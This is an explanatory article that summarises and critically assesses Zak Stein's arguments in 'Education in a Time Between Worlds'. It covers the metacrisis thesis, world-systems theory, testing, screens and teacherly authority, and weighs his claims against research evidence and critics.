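# Zak Stein's "Education in a Time Between Worlds": its argument about education, technology and civilizational risk

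## What is the book, and what does "a time between worlds" mean?

In *Education in a Time Between Worlds* (2019), the American philosopher of education Zachary (Zak) Stein argues that the present world order is ending, that no successor has settled into place, and that what follows will depend on how societies shape their next generation. Bright Alliance published the book, a 354-page paperback with an introduction and six essays, on 1 March 2019. Later that year, in *Education is the Metacrisis* (2019), Stein wrote that the six essays develop a single idea, that people now live in a period when the nature of education itself is changing.

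### Stein and the six essays

Stein came to the subject through testing. He studied philosophy and religion at Hampshire College, then took graduate degrees at Harvard in educational neuroscience, human development and the philosophy of education. While a student at Harvard, he co-founded what became Lectica, according to Ecoversities' *Education in a Time Between Worlds*, the page for a conference talk he gave in 2021. Lectica is a Massachusetts non-profit whose tests are meant to diagnose what a person needs to learn and recommend how to learn it. It grew out of a testing service that Theo Dawson set up in 2004, according to Lectica's *Mission statement*.

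Stein's Harvard dissertation, *Tipping the Scales* (2014), and his book *Social Justice and Educational Measurement* (2016) both apply the methods of the philosopher of justice John Rawls to standardized tests. He distinguishes efficiency-oriented testing, which treats learning as a return on money spent, from justice-oriented testing, which helps distribute educational opportunity fairly. The dissertation examines the IQ-style tests of the early twentieth century, the founding of the Educational Testing Service, and No Child Left Behind, the American law that held schools accountable for their test scores. Stein therefore objects to the purposes most educational measurement has served, not to measurement itself.

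The 2019 book opens with an introduction on theorizing education "at the edge of history". The first essay is about what might replace schooling, and proposes turning school buildings into local learning hubs. The second covers the ethics of testing and medicating children with their future economic value in mind, which Stein had also written about in a 2013 journal article. The third presents measurement as a global crisis. The fourth, "Thirteen social miracles", sketches policy proposals as design fiction, meaning imagined but workable scenarios for a society in which education is abundant. The fifth is about spiritual teachers and the market for religious education, and the sixth puts the American philosopher Ken Wilber in context.

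Wilber's integral theory influences the whole book. *Dancing with Sophia* (Schwartz and Esbjörn-Hargens, 2019) describes it as a metatheory, a framework that sorts the theories of many disciplines into one larger scheme. Drawing on it, Stein pairs every outward crisis with an inward one and argues that learners pass through levels of development that a good teacher has to recognize. Musing Mind, an interview site, introduced Stein as co-president of the Center for Integral Wisdom, where he worked closely with Wilber.

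### Where the title comes from

The phrase "a time between worlds" draws on world-systems analysis, an approach to history that the American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein founded in the 1970s. Wallerstein thought large social change should be studied at the level of the world-system rather than the nation. A world-system is a large economic and political order that works as one unit, regardless of which states govern its parts. Modern capitalism is a world-system that took shape in Europe during what the French historian Fernand Braudel called the long sixteenth century, roughly 1450 to 1640, and has since grown to include nearly all of humanity.

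In this theory a world-system has a life span. For most of it, the system recovers from slumps and wars and returns to roughly its old balance. Meanwhile, slower trends move in only one direction. Wallerstein's main example was that wages, materials and taxes each take a growing share of a product's price, partly because firms run short of poor rural regions to move to and places to dump waste for free. As such a trend nears its limit, the system stops correcting itself and swings more and more widely until another order takes hold. Wallerstein held that nobody could know beforehand whether the new order would be better or worse.

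In April 2018, Stein released a draft from his first chapter, also titled *Education In A Time Between Worlds*. In it he writes, "When a world-system reaches its structural limits an evolutionary crisis ensues". He argues that a new kind of world-system must then be born, painfully and violently. The printed version, which the host of the parenting podcast Your Parenting Mojo read aloud to him in the March 2020 episode *Education in a time between worlds*, extends the claim to any complex system. This broader claim is harder to defend, because an animal population that reaches the limits of its food supply may level off or crash without giving rise to anything new.

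At the start of the draft, Stein takes it as given that the years from 2000 to 2050 are a critical turning point for humanity and the planet. In a 2022 interview with What Is Emerging, he explained that he drew these dates from Wallerstein's transitions between world-systems, Peter Turchin's work on recurring cycles in large sets of historical data, and research on long-run history at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Stein said these models all point to the same half-century.

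Yet Stein has explained the phrase in two very different ways. In the 2018 draft, a new kind of system replaces the capitalist one. Two years later, on The Jim Rutt Show episode *Zak Stein on Education in a Time Between Worlds*, he described periods within the history of capitalism when the dominant power decays and no other has yet imposed order. Capitalism continued when dominance passed from the Dutch to the British and then to the Americans, so another such transfer would hardly require the end of schooling.

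In *Education must make History Again* (2022), Stein insists that "a time between worlds" is "not a metaphor" and narrows the definition to an economic handover that coincides with a change in media and culture. He adapts a timeline by Giovanni Arrighi, a historian of capitalism in Wallerstein's tradition, and compares it with Marshall McLuhan's media ages and the Swiss philosopher Jean Gebser's stages of consciousness. The transitions coincide twice, around the turn of the seventeenth century and the turn of the twenty-first. This works well enough as a definition but is weaker as evidence, because the boundaries between stages of consciousness are imprecise, and whoever draws the chart can move one by fifty years without contradicting any measurement.

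### Three challenges for education

Stein draws three educational challenges from this picture in the 2018 draft, and they show what he thinks the transition demands of people.

One is stewardship of the planet. Human activity now shapes the atmosphere, the land and the survival of other species, and Stein points to charts of environmental and economic trends that have steepened since 1950. For anyone who doubts climate science, nuclear weapons are evidence of the same power. Nobody prepared humanity for this responsibility. Stein calls this new age the Anthropocene and wrote in 2018 as if it were becoming a formal unit of geological time. Geologists voted that proposal down in 2024, but their decision doesn't change the trends in the charts.

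People must also live through the change of world-system itself and, if they can, steer it. Capitalism is close to encompassing everyone while it exhausts the biosphere, and Stein says no earlier system reached that combination.

The last challenge is a crisis of identity. Governments, banks and schools have lost legitimacy, and people share no sense of purpose on which a constitution could rest. Stein argues that the sources from which people make meaning are almost as depleted as natural resources. He uses Wilber's pairing of outer and inner to distinguish the responses needed: the outer crises call for new infrastructure and educational technology, while the inner one calls for rebuilding academic knowledge and for release from what educators call the hidden curriculum, the lessons that children absorb from a school's routines without any teacher intending to teach them.

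### Education is wider than schooling

Stein says that everything depends on education, by which he means all the ways a society forms its next generation. Schools are a fairly recent part of this. His example on The Jim Rutt Show was the grocery store. A child who grows up with one learns what food looks like, where it comes from and how to get it, though this is on no syllabus. Children learn from energy, water and transport systems in the same way. Stein credits the idea to the American philosopher John Dewey, citing *Democracy and Education* (1916) for the view that a civilization reproduces itself through a web of education much broader than its schools.

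Stein concludes that schooling as the industrial age built it can end without education ending. In the 2018 draft he wants that kind of schooling to end, but he also wants public school buildings kept, generously funded and put to new use. He rejects both selling schools to private firms and leaving parents to teach alone at home. He also concludes that reforming schools alone will usually fail, because the surrounding institutions have to change too. For example, a school that taught children to care only for meaningful work would send them into a labour market that offers little of it.

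Stein's definition is so broad that even grocery stores and power grids educate. "Education is changing" then comes close to meaning "society is changing", and it becomes hard to say what evidence would show that education was the cause. Stein moves freely between this wide sense, which he needs to make education fundamental, and a narrower one, deliberate teaching and upbringing, which he needs to make it something people can act on.

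### Reductive human capital theory

Stein thinks nearly all present policy follows the rival view, which he calls reductive human capital theory. Economists use the term "human capital" for skills treated as an asset, where money spent on training brings a return much as money spent on a machine does. In the reductive version, education exists to supply the economy with skilled workers. Stein traces the modern talk of an educational crisis to *A Nation at Risk*, a 1983 Reagan administration report that he reads as a warning that a coming shortage of human capital would endanger American security and power. On The Jim Rutt Show, he placed No Child Left Behind and President Obama's Race to the Top in the same tradition.

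He objects that the theory misjudges where skill comes from. Before a school can teach a child skills employers will pay for, someone has fed the child, got them out of bed and given them a sense of why effort is worthwhile. Mothers have done most of this work, unpaid. An economy that looks to families and schools only for skills gains efficiency in the short run, but depletes the other things they provide. Eventually, workers have the skills but lack motivation, inventiveness and a moral compass, and productivity suffers too.

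Society could pay for the missing work. In the 2018 draft, Stein favours stipends for parents who take part in education, or a basic income for everyone. But on Your Parenting Mojo, he imagined a mother whose income depended on how well she mothered, and whose child would have to wonder whether she cared out of love or for the wage. He thinks teaching resembles parenting in this respect. These positions are compatible only if the payments don't depend on a score.

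This is a strong argument against a policy that rewards only test results, but human capital theory need not be so narrow. The economist James Heckman has argued for decades that perseverance and self-control are valuable skills and that families form them early. An economist who agrees with Heckman could accept Stein's account of the damage and conclude that governments should invest more in families. Stein and that economist would still disagree about the case of the paid mother, where measuring and rewarding a good may change what it is. Stein gives a plausible mechanism for that change, but he doesn't estimate how much of the decline he sees in families and schools it explains.

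### If the dates are wrong

World-systems analysis solidly supports the more modest part of Stein's historical premise, that capitalism began in a particular period, has changed its centre several times, and is not guaranteed to last. But his fifty-year window is far shorter than the one earlier time between worlds on his timeline, the passage from feudal to capitalist Europe, which took nearly two centuries by Braudel's reckoning. Turchin's cycles don't justify the shorter window, because a cycle of inequality, elite rivalry and breakdown can end and begin again within the same kind of society.

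Critics go further and doubt that anyone can predict a terminal crisis. In *Does Capitalism Have a Future?* (2013), to which Wallerstein also contributed, the sociologist Michael Mann denied that societies form systems with a single logic. He saw overlapping networks of economic, military, political and ideological power, with no law driving them to a common end, and thought a long period of slow-growing capitalism was quite possible. Karl Popper had made a more general objection in the 1950s, arguing that the course of history depends on what people will learn, which nobody can know in advance.

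Mann did take climate change and nuclear war seriously as threats, and here Stein has stronger support than Wallerstein's theory of costs gives him. On the podcast Your Parenting Mojo, Stein appealed to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that modelled what happens when population and industry keep expanding on a finite planet. Those limits are physical, so they would apply to a socialist economy as much as to a capitalist one, and they could take effect even with no successor to capitalism in sight.

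Stein says that exact dates are not the point, and for much of the book he is right. Whether a test treats children justly, or whether an economy wears out the families it relies on, does not depend on the year 2050. The case for preparing people to look after the planet needs only the environmental trends. But the dating does matter for the claim of exceptional leverage, the idea that a new design for education could now set the course of a whole civilization. Stein's own historical model only partly supports this claim. John Amos Comenius (1592–1670), the Moravian bishop and educational reformer, planned a universal system of learning for all peoples. By Stein's account, states and capital took the parts that suited them, the textbooks and the graded classes, and left the rest.

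Education works slowly, over generations, and a child born in 2026 will be 24 in 2050. If the turning point is as near as Stein believes, people who have already finished school will make most of the decisions. He told *What Is Emerging* that identities and worldviews must change before governments and economies do, because people who redesign institutions with their present outlook will create worse problems than they solve. But he conceded that he finds this hard to argue to people who work on AI and nuclear security, because education will have been for nothing if they fail.

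## Why does Stein say that education is the metacrisis, and how has the claim been received?

Stein uses "metacrisis" to mean a crisis in how people understand themselves and the world, which he thinks lies behind the better-known crises in ecology, economics and politics. He calls it an educational crisis. He first made the case at length in *If education is not the answer you are asking the wrong question* (Stein, 2019), an essay for Perspectiva, a British charity that brings together scholars, artists and activists. Perspectiva reissued it in January 2022 as *Education is the Metacrisis*.

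Stein uses "metacrisis" in more than one way. On The Jim Rutt Show, he said it could mean all the crises added together, whatever is generating them, or the state of people's own minds and skills. The essay's argument depends on the last two being the same thing, which Stein has to prove.

### The lost hiker

Stein asks readers to imagine a hiker who has lost the map. Getting back to camp is already hard, and panic makes it much harder. The frightened hiker decides that camp must be in one direction, runs that way, and ends up exhausted and further away. The lost map is the crisis, and the hiker's state of mind is the metacrisis. Stein thinks societies that feel lost behave the same way, seizing on any measure that looks like a guide even when nobody knows what ought to be measured.

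Step by step, his argument runs as follows:

1. A society survives only if each new generation can take over its work, its institutions and its reasons for cooperating.
2. Young people don't inherit these things automatically. Adults have to pass them on, and this is education in Stein's broad sense.
3. To pass them on, a society needs broadly shared answers to four questions: what is the case, how can it be done, who should do it, and why do it?
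4. The answers depend on one another, so a society can't supply one and neglect the rest.
5. Modern societies no longer have agreed answers.
6. People who lack them mishandle problems such as climate change and teach their children to do the same.
7. Therefore no crisis will have a lasting solution until education changes.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the argument weakens later, as the hiker example shows. The hiker panics after losing the map, so the panic makes the crisis worse but didn't cause it. By 2022 Stein was making a stronger claim. In *Education Must Make History Again*, Stein calls education "the root of all more specific crises" and says that the fundamental problem in climate change is how people think and choose, and what they pass on, rather than carbon dioxide.

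In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it is now recovering. This took trained chemists and politicians who believed them, which fits the first two premises, but the schools and universities of the time were good enough. Stein therefore needs a reason to think that today's problems demand abilities that existing education can't produce. Jonathan Rowson, Perspectiva's director, suggests one in his foreword to the essay, where he cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that climate change seems to exceed humanity's present cognitive and emotional abilities. If Metzinger is right, education is the obvious source of the missing abilities. But cheaper clean energy could also make the task easier without any change in people's abilities.

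### Four crises

Stein divides the metacrisis into four, each with a question that people can no longer answer together.

| Crisis | Unanswered question | Stein's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | What is the case? | People lose their grip on what is real |
| Capability | How can it be done? | Infrastructure fails because too few people can run it |
| Legitimacy | Who should do it? | Citizens abandon all organized political bodies |
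| Meaning | Why do it? | Extreme alienation and a general mental health crisis |

An epidemic would raise all four questions at once. People have to find out whether a vaccine works, and someone has to be able to make it. An authority has to recommend it and be believed. Healthy people need a reason to accept inconvenience for the sake of strangers.

The model comes from *Legitimation Crisis* (1975), by the German social philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He thought that economic crises no longer threatened Western capitalism in the way Marx had expected because governments now managed them. The strain could instead appear as a rationality crisis, in which administrators fail to make coherent decisions; a legitimation crisis, in which citizens withdraw their loyalty; or a motivation crisis, in which the culture stops giving people reasons to work and take part. Stein's capability, legitimacy and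 meaning crises roughly correspond to these, but his sense-making crisis has no close counterpart.

Stein says that he has gone far beyond Habermas, and he also reverses Habermas's order by starting from the mind. Habermas started from the economy and traced its strains into the state and then into people's motives. Someone who kept that order would expect a crisis of meaning to last as long as the economic arrangements that feed it, no matter how good the teaching was.

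Stein gives two examples of what happens when a society answers only one of the four questions. Scientists whose lives have no meaning create monstrosities, and people with rich sources of meaning but no mathematics or technical skill become easy to lead. He thinks modern education has repeatedly made such mistakes. Courses in science and engineering address capability, while the human potential movement, the postwar enthusiasm for therapy and personal growth, addresses meaning. He says mass public schooling began as a way to make governments seem legitimate and to teach a view of the world that supported them. He concludes that modern education answered only two of the four questions, though in his own history it seems to have answered three.

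The four crises plausibly affect one another, but Stein makes the stronger claim that none can be resolved without the others, and he warns that piecemeal efforts may be making things worse. Yet a country can train more nurses without first agreeing on the purpose of life. If the stronger claim were true, it would also be very hard to know where to begin.

### Nuclear plants and their waste

Stein sees education as the point of leverage because people die but their jobs still have to be done. His most concrete example comes from The Jim Rutt Show's *Zak Stein on Educational Systems Collapse* (2020). A society that builds nuclear reactors creates jobs that only highly trained people can do, and the waste will need expert care for thousands of years. Universities therefore have to keep training physicists and engineers, and schools have to keep preparing students for those degrees. If a pandemic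 or an economic collapse interrupts this training, a few deaths may leave nobody who knows how to run the reactor.

Something similar happened on a small scale in the 2000s, when the United States was refurbishing an old nuclear warhead and found that it no longer knew how to make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The original makers had kept few records, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers eventually worked out the process again, which took several years and tens of millions of dollars. They could do this because the country still trained engineers, whereas Stein is worried about a society that doesn't train people who could recover lost knowledge.

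The example works better for reactors than for waste. Finland has dug a repository called Onkalo deep into its bedrock. Its designers planned for the failure that Stein fears, and they intend the site to stay safe after workers have sealed it and left. But people still have to finish and fill such repositories, and most countries with nuclear waste don't have one.

The show's host, Jim Rutt, asked whether an oppressive school system might keep a society stable better than a just one. Stein replied that it might for a while, but that in the long run fear and unfairness destroy the motivation that difficult learning requires, and the testing and surveillance needed to keep order become expensive. He calls this the inefficiency of injustice. The Soviet Union is a difficult case for this argument because it trained world-class physicists under a dictatorship for decades, and its eventual collapse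 had little to do with how it taught physics.

### Is transmission already failing?

On The Jim Rutt Show, Stein said that intergenerational transmission is failing and may already have failed. He said education has been mismanaged since about 1972. He described something close to generational warfare, with older people holding on to assets and senior jobs while the young carry student debt.

Figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, support part of this. Between 2018 and 2022, member countries' average scores on its PISA tests of fifteen-year-olds fell by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading. The OECD treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning. Science scores hardly changed. The pandemic explains some of the fall, but average reading scores had been falling since about 2012.

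Adults have not done much better. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. Among those with earlier results, literacy clearly improved over the decade only in Finland and Denmark and declined in many others, while numeracy rose in eight.

The longer American record doesn't fit Stein's date. In the national long-term tests, thirteen-year-olds did better in reading in 2012 than in 1971, and much better in mathematics than in 1973. By 2023 they had lost the whole gain in reading and most of the gain in mathematics. This reversal is serious, but it began forty years too late to be the decay he describes.

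The evidence on legitimacy looks more favorable to Stein's claim. In 1964 about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right most of the time, and in recent years only about one in five has said so. Stein says that a loss of legitimate authority in schools and universities produced this wider distrust. But most of the fall came before 1980, in the years of Vietnam and Watergate, which gave Americans other reasons to distrust their government.

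The evidence shows that measured skills have recently declined in many rich countries, but not that transmission between generations has broken down as a whole. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a generation has inherited a sense of purpose.

### Comenius as a precedent

Stein sees the work of Comenius in the seventeenth century as a case where education changed the course of history.

Comenius was a religious refugee from the Thirty Years' War. At a time when schoolmasters commonly beat boys to make them learn Latin, he wanted lessons to follow a child's curiosity and stage of development. His *Orbis Pictus*, an early picture book for children, paired each picture with descriptions in Latin and the pupil's own language. Stein admires it as a new use of print, and says Comenius's textbooks stayed in circulation for more than two centuries.

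Comenius cared more about a system of universal wisdom he called pansophy, which would join science, religion and politics. Its central institution would be a "School of Schools", a body of scholars who would gather and test the world's knowledge and pass it on to schools everywhere. Samuel Hartlib, who organized a circle of reformers in London, brought Comenius to England to present the plan, but civil war was breaking out and Comenius left for Sweden. Stein credits Hartlib's circle with founding the Royal Society in 1660 according to Comenius's plan.

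Stein is not always a careful historian. In an endnote he says Francis Bacon helped found the Royal Society in 1660, though Bacon had died in 1626. Hartlib never became a fellow. Stein also repeats a story that Comenius encouraged Descartes to publish his *Meditations*, but the two men met in 1642, a year after the book came out.

The bigger problem is that the story seems to count against the thesis. Stein says that technology, war and economics all stem from educational realities. But in his own account, printing made Comenius's textbooks possible, war drove Comenius from country to country, and his reforms of whole school systems largely failed in his lifetime. Stein sees these reforms as a path not taken, and the modern world might have been kinder if Europe had taken it. But states and firms kept only the parts that suited them, which suggests that an educational idea shapes history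 when powerful people have a use for it.

### Which has to change first?

Stein's broad definition of education is a problem here too, since it lets any failure of judgement or trust count as an educational one. His partial answer, in the Comenius essay, is that people make history when they *intentionally* change how they pass on knowledge, skills and character. This claim is narrower and could turn out to be false. In 2019 he said that changes in a society's education are ultimately the cause of "any and all political revolutions". On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt offered two counterexamples, England in 1688 and the American Revolution. In both, the law changed abruptly and, at least in part, before people did, although frontier life had already made many Americans independent. Stein agreed that these were good examples. He added that mass schooling spread quickly along with the American and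 French revolutions, which makes it look at least as much like a result as a cause.

Stein also weakens his own thesis, since he thinks school reform depends on wider change. He applies the same reasoning to families. When Rutt described homes too troubled for a preschool programme to make a difference, Stein said the explanation was economic and warned against blaming parents for the effects of poverty. This is humane and probably right, but it implies that change depends on wages and housing rather than education.

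Stein accepts that there is a chicken-and-egg problem. Voters need a better education before they will choose better schools, and anyone trying to repair a failed system is also a product of it. He replies that education and society have to change together. Rutt, who holds much the same view, expects this to take two or three generations. But if education and society shape each other, education is not the root of the crisis, though Stein may still be right that reformers neglect it.

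### The new person, and who decides

On the same programme, Rutt read aloud a line from the printed book saying that a new kind of society would require a new kind of human. Rutt has a rule against trying to create one. He mentioned the Nazis, the Marxist–Leninists and the Khmer Rouge, who set out to remake people and killed those who didn't fit.

Stein said that he now prefers "a new kind of person", and that his position is the opposite of theirs. He argued that every large change in how people live already alters them. The electrical grid, for example, has produced people who can't start a fire. He wants societies to take responsibility for such changes, through education rather than force. He also rejects biomedical enhancement because he thinks it would make the modern idea of a person permanent.

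This answers the charge that Stein wants what the Khmer Rouge wanted, but it leaves open who would do the shaping. Rutt asked about that too, recalling that somebody had decided he should have to recite the Lord's Prayer and the Pledge of Allegiance at school in the early 1960s. Stein answered that everybody has to decide. Communities would choose what to teach, but through a common process that guaranteed certain standards. When Rutt objected that some places would then teach that climate change is a hoax, Stein said that the aim is to change how people think, not what they think. He imagined facilitated, face-to-face conversations in small groups, but admitted that this was utopian and that he didn't know exactly what it would look like.

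However, a common process can't be neutral. If it requires people to weigh scientific evidence, it already rules out the view that climate change is a hoax, and whoever writes the standards decides much of what children will learn. That may be defensible, since every school system does it, but it needs to be defended as a choice.

Some of Stein's later writing makes the problem worse. In the Comenius essay, he says that people who work between worlds are often beyond conventional notions of good and evil. An endnote praises "invisible colleges", small groups bound by trust and secrecy that develop the ideas a later civilization will rely on. Stein considers their invisibility "essential for their success". This is hard to reconcile with the promise that everybody decides. A secret group may have good reasons to hide from persecutors, as Comenius's contemporaries sometimes did, but the public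 can't correct a plan it doesn't know about.

### Who took up the idea

The warmest reception came from people who were already working with Stein or on similar ideas. Rowson had been writing about *Bildung*, the German tradition of education as the formation of a whole person, and found that Stein's ideas matched his own. In 2022 he called the idea of a time between worlds a premise of Perspectiva's work. Rowson is Stein's publisher and collaborator, so his praise shouldn't count as a review.

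Stein and Rowson also tried to put the thesis into practice through the Transformative Education Alliance, which had support from two charitable foundations. Stein wrote the 2019 essay as its first concept paper. The alliance was meant to find out which educational movements addressed which of the four crises, help the best of them cooperate, and then try out new forms of education that addressed all four. The PDF version of the essay lists the movements Stein had in mind, from outdoor and project-based learning to coding camps and fundamentalist religious schools. He admitted that the list was inadequate and promised a systematic one later. By January 2022 Rowson was describing the alliance as dormant. He blamed limited capacity, Perspectiva's other commitments and COVID-19, and said he hoped to revive it. The alliance produced no results by which to judge the thesis, and its failure to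 get going is little evidence of whether the thesis is true.

Outside Perspectiva, the idea spread mainly through podcasts and conferences. It appealed to followers of Wilber's integral theory and to metamodernists, who seek a culture to follow both modern confidence and postmodern doubt. It also reached "Game B", a loose movement that wants to replace today's competitive social order. Rutt, one of the movement's leading voices, said in 2020 that its main Facebook group had about 2,000 members. He at first thought Stein saw every problem as educational, but changed his mind when he saw how much attention the book gives to other institutions. Ecoversities, a network of alternative places of learning, reprinted Stein's essay for a conference in February 2022. The hosts of Deep Transformation's *The Future of Education and Civilization* later introduced his view that education is fundamental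 to whether a civilization can last.

Few independent academic reviews of the book or the essay exist. Scholars of environmental education have begun to cite Stein, but as one of several writers who use the term "metacrisis", without testing his argument. Murphy and Mui (2026) reach a similar position by another route in *Reimagining Education in the Metacrisis with Sartre, Dufourmantelle and Stiegler*. They start from the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's view that technology and capitalism are destroying teaching and learning. They name inadequate education as one driver of the metacrisis, alongside a modern habit of treating nature and other people as things to dominate. Their claim is more modest than Stein's and easier to defend.

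## What does the book say technology does to learning, and what should it do instead?

Stein thinks digital technology could change education as much as the printing press did but has started badly. In a 2020 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, *Zak Stein on Education, Tech & Religion*, he complained that people hear "digital education" and picture a child alone with videos and quizzes. He wants technology to bring learners and teachers together, but he thinks the companies that run most of it profit from keeping people at their screens.

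### Information and education

In the 2018 draft, Stein separates informational environments from educational ones. A search engine or social network supplies information, but it doesn't make users examine how they know what they believe or push them to outgrow their present way of thinking. Often nobody there is in a position to guide them. Most open platforms leave every decision to the learner, which Stein considers the classic mistake of progressive teaching.

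On The Jim Rutt Show, Stein described a child watching a YouTube video about the American Revolution. A teacher might follow it with something slightly harder, or with a video about one of the people involved, and YouTube probably has everything the teacher would need. But its algorithm picks the next video to keep the child watching, so that the company can sell advertisements. Stein thinks a curriculum is largely a sequence, so it matters a great deal who chooses the order and why.

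Readers in a public library also choose for themselves, and many people have educated themselves in one. Stein's distinction works better as a claim about what most learners need than as a way to sort technologies into two kinds.

### Teacherly authority

Stein thinks these environments lack teacherly authority, which is a learner's justified trust in someone who knows more and is helping them learn. On The Jim Rutt Show, he stressed that both people must be aware that one is teaching the other. A child who picks up a habit just by being around an adult is learning, but not through teacherly authority. The roles can also change, and Stein is the learner when a mechanic explains what is wrong with his car.

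Schools damage this trust when they make children obey teachers who have little to teach them, because the children then distrust the good teachers too. Borrowing heavily for a degree can also damage it, because the student may start to think like a customer and expect to be right, when learning requires a willingness to be wrong. Online, fame and follower counts make people look knowledgeable when they aren't. Stein believes many people can no longer recognize real expertise, or resent it when they do.

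Stein traces teacherly authority back to joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is doing so. He draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who spent two decades comparing apes with young children. In one experiment from this research, an adult hides a treat in one of several containers and points to the right one. Fourteen-month-old children usually understand. Chimpanzees look where the finger is pointing and then choose more or less at random. They do better when a person reaches for the container as if to take the food, which shows they can work out what a rival wants. Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees don't expect anyone to be telling them something helpful.

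In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues tested 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as following a gaze or copying a solution, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent.

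Stein told Rutt that teacherly authority is therefore the trait that makes humans human, though he admitted that Tomasello doesn't put it that way. Some psychologists reply that the comparison was unfair, because the children had grown up among people who pointed things out to them all day. Sharing attention also differs from teaching. The anthropologist David Lancy has collected many accounts of societies in which children learn mainly by watching adults and joining in, with little deliberate instruction. Stein's definition leaves out that kind of learning. Tomasello's work gives him good grounds for saying that human learning is unusually social, but weaker grounds for saying that it depends on a teacher.

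### What screens displace

Stein argues that children develop through long stretches of shared attention with adults and other children, and that screens harm them by taking up some of that time. A child can't share attention with a tablet, and the parent may be looking at a phone as well. Companies that sell advertising earn more the longer both stay on their screens.

The advertisements also teach children what is normal, what counts as an illness and what sort of person to be. Stein regards them as one of the main educational forces in modern society. He said the same thing happened with television, whose early supporters promised that it would educate a democracy before it came to depend on sponsors.

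Rutt gave a contrasting example from around 1980, when he worked for The Source, an early online service that charged $100 to join and $10 an hour. Its designers tried to get customers what they wanted as fast as possible, because anyone who ran up an $800 bill would leave. This suggests that how a company makes money matters more than the screen.

Brushe and colleagues (2024) looked directly for displacement of talk by screens in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk When Children Are Aged 12 to 36 Months*. They had young children in 220 Australian families wear small recorders. At age three, each extra minute of screen time was associated with about seven fewer words from adults and one fewer back-and-forth exchange. The study can't show that screens caused the drop in talk, since an exhausted parent may both talk less and turn on the television.

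*Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) reports an experiment that tests the cause more directly. Nine-month-old American babies attended twelve laboratory sessions of about 25 minutes over four weeks. Mandarin speakers read to sixteen of them and played with them, while a comparison group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the babies could distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English doesn't use. The Mandarin group scored about 66 per cent and the English group about 57, where guessing would give 50. Other babies saw or heard recordings of the same Mandarin speakers with the same books and toys, and did no better than the babies who had heard only English.

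The groups were small, and the test covered a single pair of sounds. A recording also differs from a visitor in that it comes through a screen and can't respond. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) separated these differences in *Skype Me!* by teaching new verbs to 36 two-year-olds. The children learned from an adult in the room or on a live video call, but not from a recording of an adult's call with another child. This is good evidence for Stein's view of joint attention but weaker evidence for his suspicion of screens, since the children on the live call learned through one.

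### Raising children and designing them

Stein thinks schools make a related mistake when they work on children instead of with them. On The Jim Rutt Show he contrasted raising a child with designing one, a distinction he took from Habermas's book *The Future of Human Nature*. A parent who raises a child looks for goals they can share, and the child can object. Someone who designs a child decides on the result and intervenes to produce it.

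One of Stein's examples is standardized testing, which he blames more than anything else for the loss of trust in schools, because pupils know that even a teacher who loves them needs them to score well. He prefers assessment that happens every day without a formal test, as in an apprenticeship. He judges a testing system with Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, by asking whether people would accept the system if they didn't know whether they would be rich, poor or disabled. He thinks the SAT, the American college admissions test, fails by this standard because scores rise with family income and richer families can pay for coaching.

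But people behind the veil would also have to ask what colleges would use instead of test scores, since money buys help with essays and impressive hobbies too. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology brought back its SAT requirement in 2022, it said the scores helped it find well-prepared applicants from poorer backgrounds.

Medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) worries Stein more. He was sympathetic to parents who feel they have no choice, and he set aside the science of the drugs. He objects to adults turning to medication before they consider other causes. Using Wilber's scheme of four perspectives, he told The Jim Rutt Show that a child who can't concentrate may have a neurological difficulty, but may also be breathing bad air, have a private reason to be distracted, or attend a school where nobody pays attention. Doctors can't learn the child's reasons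 by examining his brain, so they have to ask him. If the adults go straight to a prescription, the child may conclude that he is defective and never hear why the lesson was worth his time.

*Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Month of School Enrollment* (Layton et al., 2018) supports part of this. In American states where children must turn five by 1 September to start school, those born in August are the youngest in their class and those born in September are the oldest. Doctors had diagnosed ADHD in about 85 of every 10,000 children born in August, compared with 64 of every 10,000 born in September. A month's difference in birthday doesn't change a child's brain, so some of those diagnoses must reflect how young a child seems compared with classmates.

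In another study, Pelham and colleagues (2022) taught 173 children with ADHD at a summer programme, giving each child medication for three weeks and a placebo for three. On medication the children finished more arithmetic problems and broke fewer rules, but they learned no more vocabulary or subject material than on the placebo. This seems to fit Stein's fear that the drugs make children easier to manage. Still, in twin studies genes account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in ADHD symptoms, and calmer behaviour can save a child from accidents and constant punishment. Stein is right to ask about the school first, but for some children that won't be enough.

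The book's third essay is about measurement on a planetary scale. In the abstract of a talk on the same theme, *On the Ethics of Planetary Scale Measurement Meta-Structures* (2019), Stein warned that the internet of things is "becoming an internet of people", and that people turn into things once others measure them. Sensors and software now record beliefs and values as well as goods and prices. He called the ideal of measuring everything on Earth logically absurd and ethically undesirable. School software is already part of this. He told The Jim Rutt Show that some of it can record a pupil's every mouse click, and that companies tend to use whatever surveillance a technology allows.

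Stein also knows that measurement can protect people. Under feudalism, local lords could change weights and measures to suit themselves, and the metric system took that power away. In the talk he asked whether a test leaves room for each person to get a different result or sorts everyone into a handful of types. According to *How metrics shape and impact our lives* (2018), a blogger's summary of a paper Stein wrote in 2015, he wants ordinary people to help design the measures that affect them. That is a sensible demand, although a detailed, unique profile of every child would require more surveillance than a crude label.

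### A new chalkboard

In the 2018 draft, Stein writes that "educational technologies should be bringing people together away from screens". He wants the computer to replace the chalkboard and the textbook, but not the teacher. He thinks it works best when it starts a conversation or an activity and people then put it aside. He bases this on research that, he says, shows people learn best through lasting relationships, emotional involvement and practical experience.

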